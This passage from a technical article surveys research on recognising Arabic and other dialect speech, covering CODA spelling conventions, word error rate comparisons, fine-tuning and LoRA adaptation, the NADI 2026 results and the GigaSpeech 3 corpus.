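The other solution is to agree on a spelling convention. *Conventional Orthography for Dialectal Arabic* (Habash, Diab and Rambow, 2012) proposed one for Egyptian Arabic, called CODA. Habash, Eryani and colleagues later extended it to the dialects of 28 cities, from Rabat to Muscat.

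CODA gives each dialect word one spelling. It keeps the dialect's vocabulary, grammar and word order, but follows MSA spelling conventions as far as possible. Cairenes pronounce the word for "revolution" as *sawra*, and CODA spells it with the *th* of MSA *thawra*. One-letter words such as *w* are attached to the next word. The negative is written separately, so transcribers who follow the rules always write "he does not say it" as *mā byqwlhāsh* instead of choosing among the 27 spellings.

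The rules take work to learn because, to spell a word, a transcriber has to know its MSA relative, whether the difference in sound is on a list of permitted changes, and whether a special rule overrides the general one. CAMeL Guidelines' *CODA*, the current rulebook, describes the system as an "ad hoc convention" and compares it to English spelling, which is partly phonetic and partly historical. Its developers still revise it, so two collections that follow CODA may spell some words differently.

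CODA also helps scoring only if the model's output follows it, and Whisper's doesn't. Habash and colleagues cite an estimate that about 24% of the words in Egyptian text depart from CODA. If a model recognized every word correctly but spelled the way Egyptians do online, its WER against a CODA reference would be around 24%. Avoiding this would require fine-tuning the model on CODA transcripts or converting its output with another program, and the conversion could introduce or hide mistakes.

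### How much of the dialect gap is spelling?

Merging interchangeable letters explains little of the gap between dialects and Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), because it lowers the word error rate (WER) on MSA too. In the comparison by Waheed's team, it lowered large-v2's WER by 5.8 points on Egyptian, 1.6 on Moroccan, and between 2.9 and 7.7 on read MSA. Large-v3's seven-point improvement on Sudanese therefore can't simply be subtracted from its gap with MSA.

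Spelling differences that a normalizer misses matter more. After normalization, careful Egyptian transcribers still disagree on about 15% of words. On Sudanese speech, large-v3 had a WER of 59.3%, so it matched perhaps 41% to 50% of the reference words, depending on how many words it added. If Sudanese transcribers disagree as often as Egyptian ones, and the scorer wrongly rejected 15% of the words the model recognized, then another 7 to 9 words in every 100 were right and the true WER is a little over 50%.

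Scoring against five reference transcripts removed 45% of the measured error on the 2017 Egyptian recordings. The same proportional reduction would give a more generous estimate of about 33% WER for large-v3 on Sudanese. That is probably too low, because the method also stops counting missing fillers and some real mistakes as errors. Even 33% is about twice large-v3's WER on MSA, which was between 15% and 19% in the Arabic benchmarks and would also fall a little with more lenient scoring.

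Character error rates (CERs), which depend less on spelling, are also higher on Sudanese Arabic than on read MSA. Large-v3's CER on Sudanese was 31.5% after normalization. Loops add to that figure, but the 2022 fine-tuned model, which didn't loop, still had a CER of 24.6%. Large-v2's CER on read MSA was between 4% and 7%.

Many of the remaining errors have nothing to do with spelling. In another of Hamed's clips, someone quickly says *lā bāljd yʿny* ("no, seriously, I mean"), running the words together. The fine-tuned turbo model wrote *lbt jt yʿny*, which is wrong under any spelling convention.

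## Fine-tuning on dialect speech and how far the gains carry

Fine-tuning a recognizer on dialect speech usually lowers its error rate on more speech from the same collection. That improvement may barely transfer to a different dialect or group of speakers, or even to another collection in the same dialect. Fine-tuning on Sudanese television programmes halved the errors of Hamed's turbo model on new speakers from those programmes, but did not clearly improve it on other Sudanese broadcasts.

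*Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* fine-tuned large-v3 on about 47 hours of calls to an advice charity in north-east Scotland, and separately on 46 hours of calls to a housing association in the south-east. It tested both models on both sets of calls. The table gives word error rates (WERs) in percent.

| Model | North-east calls | South-east calls | Read British English |
|---|---|---|---|
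| Whisper large-v3 | 33.6 | 22.2 | 3.6 |
| Fine-tuned on the north-east | 24.0 | 20.8 | 4.0 |
| Fine-tuned on the south-east | 30.8 | 17.3 | 4.0 |

On each region's calls, the model trained on the other region achieved about 29% of the improvement that the same region's model did. Some of the carried-over improvement may have little to do with Scottish speech, since both collections are phone calls about housing and money problems.

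Fine-tuning can also make a model worse on speech that differs from its training data. Talafha's team made Whisper worse at Egyptian Arabic by fine-tuning it on read Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). Cheung, Lam and Wu (2026), in *When Does Fine-Tuning Hurt?*, report a similar loss within Cantonese. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR, which already handled Cantonese well, on about six hours of scripted speech. Its character error rate (CER) fell from 9.7% to 3.3% on other scripted recordings but rose from 9.1% to 14.1% on spontaneous conversations. Making each training step ten times smaller kept the gain on scripted speech and roughly halved the increase in errors on conversations. The small Whisper model improved on both kinds of speech, but it had much less accuracy to lose, since its CER on the same conversations started at 62.7%.

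### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in a model, about 1.5 billion of them in Whisper large-v3. The training program has to store several more numbers for each weight, so it needs an expensive graphics card. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs less memory because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

Most of a network's weights sit in large matrices. For one such matrix W, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B:

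W′ = W + A × B

A 1,280 × 1,280 matrix W, a common size in Whisper large, has 1,638,400 weights. If A has 32 columns and B has 32 rows (a rank of 32), they have 81,920 weights in total, or 5% as many. However, training can then change W in only 32 independent directions. After training, developers can add the product of A and B to W, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original. They can also store A and B as a small file, called an adapter, and keep one for each dialect.

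LoRA often improves accuracy less than full fine-tuning. *GLoRIA* (Mehralian, Farasyn and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 411 hours of informal conversation in Dutch dialects, recorded in Belgium, French Flanders and the south of the Netherlands. The researchers adapted a Dutch recognizer to five dialect regions and tested it on those and four others. The average WER was 63.0% before adaptation, 36.5% after full fine-tuning and 40.4% after LoRA, which trained a tenth as many weights. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 67.7% without adaptation.

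The proposed method did best, at 34.6%. It treats A × B as a sum of separate directions and multiplies each by a number that a small network calculates from the interview's latitude and longitude. A village between two dialect areas therefore gets a blend of both adaptations.

With full fine-tuning, WER fell by an average of 30.6 points in the five training regions and 21.5 points in the four regions not used for training, so about 70% of the gain carried over. This is a favourable test of transfer, because the recordings come from one collection and three of those four regions are transitional areas between larger dialects. In Limburg, whose dialect departs further from standard Dutch, WER fell by only 13 points, to 48.4%.

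### ArTST and the held-out Arabic dialects

In an early test of transfer across many Arabic dialects, Djanibekov, Toyin and colleagues (2024) pretrained one version of the speech model ArTST mostly on Modern Standard Arabic broadcasts and another on a mixture that also included dialects from 17 countries (*Dialectal Coverage And Generalization in Arabic Speech Recognition*). Pretraining here means learning from speech without transcripts and, separately, from text.

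They then fine-tuned the models on one of three sets of transcribed speech. MGB-2 and QASR both come from Al Jazeera, and QASR is larger and contains more dialect. The third was a joint set of about 1,500 hours of MSA and 11 dialects. They kept Algerian, Sudanese and Yemeni for testing and left them out of all the fine-tuning sets they assembled by dialect.

| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Algerian WER (%) | Sudanese WER (%) | Yemeni WER (%) |
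|---|---|---|---|---|
| mostly MSA | MGB-2 | 73.2 | 69.2 | 41.6 |
| MSA and dialects | MGB-2 | 70.8 | 69.3 | 39.5 |
| MSA and dialects | QASR | 51.7 | 46.6 | 34.8 |
| MSA and dialects | joint set | 45.2 | 40.7 | 33.1 |

Adding transcribed speech in other dialects lowered the WER by 25.6 points on Algerian, 28.6 on Sudanese and 6.4 on Yemeni. Adding dialects to the pretraining data made almost no difference on any of the three.

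The evidence is weaker than these large drops suggest. The test sets are tiny. The published percentages are consistent with about 470 words of Algerian and 920 of Sudanese, which could easily come from a handful of speakers. The dialects were also not entirely new to the model, since its pretraining data included 116 hours of Algerian, 48 of Sudanese and 53 of Yemeni speech without transcripts.

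The clips come from MASC, the collection of captioned YouTube videos that also supplied much of the joint set. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning how MASC's captions are written. When Djanibekov and colleagues fine-tuned the model on single dialects, four hours of Kuwaiti from MASC lowered its Algerian WER from 70.8% to 58.4%. Kuwaiti and Algerian are about as far apart as Arabic dialects get, so shared vocabulary is unlikely to explain the improvement. Training on far more Egyptian data raised the Algerian WER to 73.6%.

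### NADI 2026

NADI 2026, an Arabic speech competition held that summer, used Whisper large-v3 without fine-tuning as the baseline for three recognition tests. For the low-bandwidth test, the organizers cut the sampling rate of clips from the television collection *Casablanca* to 4,000 measurements per second and then raised it back to 16,000. This removes everything above 2,000 hertz, including much of what distinguishes *s* from *f*. The mixed-dialect test used new recordings of more than 15 local varieties from six countries, and the teams did not know each clip's dialect. The third test used Tunisian speech mixed with French and English.

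This table gives the WERs, in percent, from the overview by Sullivan and colleagues.

| Test | Untuned Whisper large-v3 | Best entry | Best entry known to rely on Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-bandwidth dialect speech | 81.4 | 43.2 | 51.1 |
| Mixed dialects | 57.9 | 44.2 | 46.7 |
| Tunisian with French and English | 88.6 | 14.4 | 14.5 |

Wifaq, the winner of the low-bandwidth test, combined four encoder-only recognizers. A small language model trained on transcripts and about 440,000 dialect tweets helped each one choose between similar-sounding words. A program then aligned the four transcripts and chose each word by vote. Wifaq had trained on *Casablanca*, and the test clips came from unpublished parts of the same collection. The runner-up, Resonate, used only the official training clips and had a WER of 50.3%, still 31 points below the baseline.

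The training clips had the same filtered sound as the test, so the gap between Whisper and the winner reflects training on filtered audio as well as on dialect. Almajai (2026), in *Itgan at NADI 2026 shared task*, found that Whisper with an adapter trained on the filtered clips did worse on the mixed-dialect test than Whisper without one.

Salesteq won the mixed-dialect test but published no description of its method. NAMAA came second with an error rate of 44.7%. It did no training and ran Transcribe Arabic, a model that the company Cohere had specialized for Arabic. Almajai's entry took a vote among five Whisper models, four of them adapted, and had an error rate of 46.7%. The clips were new, so the Cohere model's result is unlikely to be due to test clips in its training data.

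Almajai also found that fine-tuning did not make up for the turbo model's short decoder. On held-out mixed-dialect clips, WER was 55.5% for the adapted turbo model, 57.2% for unadapted large-v3 and 51.8% for adapted large-v3. Most of the errors were in choosing the right dialect form of a word, which the decoder does. Turbo's extra training after its decoder was shortened may also have contributed.

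Full fine-tuning of Cohere's model, LoRA on Whisper, and a vote among ten systems finished within 0.12 points of one another on the Tunisian test. The teams had 38 hours of Tunisian training speech, enough to cut a very high error rate to about 14% on similar talks and podcasts. Almajai's adapter, which trained only 3.6% of large-v3's weights, got French and English words wrong less often than Tunisian ones (12.5% against 20.2%), so the dialect was harder for the model than the language switching.

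### GigaSpeech 3 and machine-made transcripts

The teams in NADI 2026 had tens of hours of transcribed dialect speech at most for some tests. *GigaSpeech 3*, published in November 2026, offers 39,028 hours in Algerian, Egyptian, Iraqi, Saudi and Syrian Arabic. People transcribed only about 60 hours per dialect. Software wrote the rest of the transcripts, in five steps:

1. The team collected over 80,000 hours of untranscribed speech from web channels and kept the channels used for training separate from those used for testing.
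2. For each dialect, it trained a small recognizer on the 60 transcribed hours, then grouped the recognizer's internal representations of sound into clusters.
3. A new model learned from the untranscribed speech by predicting which cluster belonged in stretches of audio that the team had hidden from it.
4. The team fine-tuned this model on the same 60 hours, had it transcribe the web audio, and discarded doubtful transcripts.
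5. It trained fresh recognizers from scratch on the machine-made transcripts alone. For Saudi and Syrian, it repeated the filtering and retraining four times.

The table below shows WERs on GigaSpeechBench, in percent. The averages for the fine-tuned Qwen3-ASR and for the recognizers in the second and third rows are calculated from the dialect results.

| Model | Algerian | Iraqi | Saudi | Syrian | Egyptian | Average |
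|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 72.0 | 51.0 | 32.8 | 19.1 | 69.8 | 49.0 |
| 60 transcribed hours only | 53.5 | 42.5 | 13.2 | 58.9 | 43.9 | 42.4 |
| Untranscribed speech, then the 60 hours | 38.5 | 31.4 | 13.0 | 15.1 | 31.8 | 25.9 |
| Separate models, machine-made transcripts | 33.6 | 30.0 | 12.1 | 14.3 | 29.3 | 23.9 |
| One model for all five and MSA | 36.8 | 28.9 | 12.8 | 16.3 | 32.8 | 25.5 |
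| Qwen3-ASR, untuned | 63.4 | 41.3 | 25.9 | 18.5 | 59.2 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-ASR, fine-tuned on GigaSpeech 3 and MSA | 47.7 | 34.5 | 16.8 | 15.9 | 41.0 | 31.2 |

Pretraining on untranscribed speech in the right dialect lowered the average WER by 16.5 points, and adding 39,000 hours of machine-made transcripts lowered it by another two. Dialect pretraining helped much less in ArTST, but ArTST's comparison model had already been pretrained on a thousand hours of Arabic broadcasts, while the recognizers in the second row of this table were trained from scratch.

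Fine-tuning the general model, Qwen3-ASR, cut its errors by a quarter, but it still performed worse than the specialized models. Qwen3-ASR has 1.7 billion parameters, while *GigaSpeech 3* describes its own recognizers as compact.

These gains carried over to other recordings of the same dialects. On eight test sets from *Casablanca*, MASC and the Saudi television collection SADA, fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-ASR's average WER from 47.1% to 37.8%. The project's own models averaged 34.4% when trained separately and 32.0% when trained together. On *Casablanca*'s Algerian speech, the separately trained model had a WER of 50.1%, compared with 82.9% for Qwen3-ASR without fine-tuning. The team didn't test any dialect outside its five, so the experiments don't show whether the gains carry over to other dialects.

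### Whether it helps to know the dialect

A single model for several dialects can treat them all alike, predict the dialect of each clip, or use a label from the user. The joint model in *GigaSpeech 3* writes a dialect label before each transcript. It predicted the label correctly for 58% to 74% of the clips in each dialect, and most of its errors were labeling clips as Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). Giving it the correct label lowered its average WER from 25.5% to 23.6%, about the same as the separate models. WER fell by 3.6 points for Egyptian but only 0.2 for Saudi, and by an average of five points for the fine-tuned Qwen3-ASR.

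Djanibekov and colleagues got the opposite result with ArTST. Their joint model's average WER was 32.6% without labels, 31.5% when it predicted the labels and 34.1% when the researchers supplied the country. On Egyptian, supplying the label raised WER from 46.8% to 61.1%.

Unreliable labels probably explain the difference. Djanibekov and colleagues used MASC, and when they inspected its "Syrian" test clips, they found that all of them were MSA. The *GigaSpeech 3* results on outside collections fit this explanation: telling the model the dialect helped on both *Casablanca* sets and on SADA, where the speech is mostly dialect, and hurt on four of the five MASC sets. A company transcribing calls from customers in Casablanca can safely tell the model to expect Moroccan Arabic, but a country label on a video doesn't reliably indicate how the people in it speak.

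Choosing between separate models carries the same risk. For the low-bandwidth test, Almajai trained one Whisper adapter on eight dialects together, then continued training a copy on each dialect. On average, each copy lowered WER by 1.9 points on its own dialect and raised it by 1.4 points on the other seven. The Algerian copy did worst on Moroccan, raising WER by 4 points even though the dialects are neighbours. A simple classifier that picked the adapter for each clip was right 65% of the time and achieved 0.8 points of the 1.9-point improvement.

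### Cost, standard speech and unseen dialects

Developers who want better dialect recognition can pretrain a model on more dialect speech, tune a model for each dialect, or build one model specialized for the whole language. They can also combine these approaches, as *GigaSpeech 3* does.

Pretraining takes the most computing. Each version of ArTST took four data-centre graphics cards two to three weeks, or roughly 1,300 to 2,000 hours on one card. Once the shared adapter exists, Almajai's eight dialect adapters can be trained in under three hours on a consumer card. Transcripts may cost more than computing. Khaled and colleagues, whose company transcribes dialect speech for its own recognizer, point out that every dialect needs annotators who speak it. Blaschke's team needed five to eight minutes of work per minute of audio for German dialects. At that rate, 60 hours of audio takes 300 to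 480 hours to transcribe. A user who downloads an existing specialized model, as NAMAA did, avoids these costs.

**Standard speech.** With dialect pretraining, ArTST's word error rate (WER) on Al Jazeera broadcasts in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) fell from 13.4% to 12.5%. Joint models also do well on MSA if their training data includes it. The *GigaSpeech 3* joint model had a 10.8% WER on MSA, and fine-tuning Qwen3-ASR on a mixture that included MSA lowered its WER from 22.2% to 13.7%.

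Fine-tuning on a dialect alone is riskier because the model can forget what it learned about other varieties. Cheung and colleagues found that fine-tuning Whisper on Cantonese made it worse at Mandarin. The medium model's CER on Mandarin rose from 6.9% to 9.0% after full fine-tuning but only to 7.0% after LoRA. In the small model, both methods raised it from 9.8% to about 12.4%. *Continual Adaptation for Pacific Indigenous Speech Recognition* (2026) attributes much of this kind of forgetting to changes in the encoder. Adapting only the encoder gave a WER of 31.3% on English, compared with 18.3% for adapting only the decoder. However, the decoder-only model did worse on Lelepa, a language of Vanuatu, with a CER of 34.7% compared with 29.9%.

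Specialization can also make a model worse at other languages, which is a problem for North African speech because it includes many French words. When Djanibekov and colleagues added English, French and Spanish to ArTST's training, its WER fell by four to seven points on speech that mixes languages but rose by as much as 16 points on some dialects.

The evidence favours training on many dialects together when the model has to recognise dialects it wasn't trained on. In the Dutch experiment, the jointly trained model had an average error rate of 39.8% on the four unseen regions. The regional models averaged 41.3%, even though the researchers picked the best of the five for each region after seeing the results. In ArTST, training on the joint set beat training on any single dialect for Algerian and Sudanese, though Saudi speech alone came within five points on Algerian and nearly matched the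 joint set on Sudanese. The Saudi set was one of the largest and covered many local varieties, which may matter more than how closely the training dialect resembles the test dialect.

A sensible approach to a dialect with little data is therefore to start with the model that already handles the language's dialects best, tune it on several of them together with the standard variety, and then train it further on the target dialect. Almajai's results on two of the hardest dialects support that order. A new adapter trained only on 1,600 Algerian clips had a WER of 74.0%, compared with 69.7% for an adapter trained on all eight dialects. Training the shared adapter further on the same Algerian clips lowered its WER to 66.6%. On Mauritanian, the WER was 80.1% for the dialect-only adapter, 76.2% for the shared adapter and 73.3% for the shared adapter after further training.
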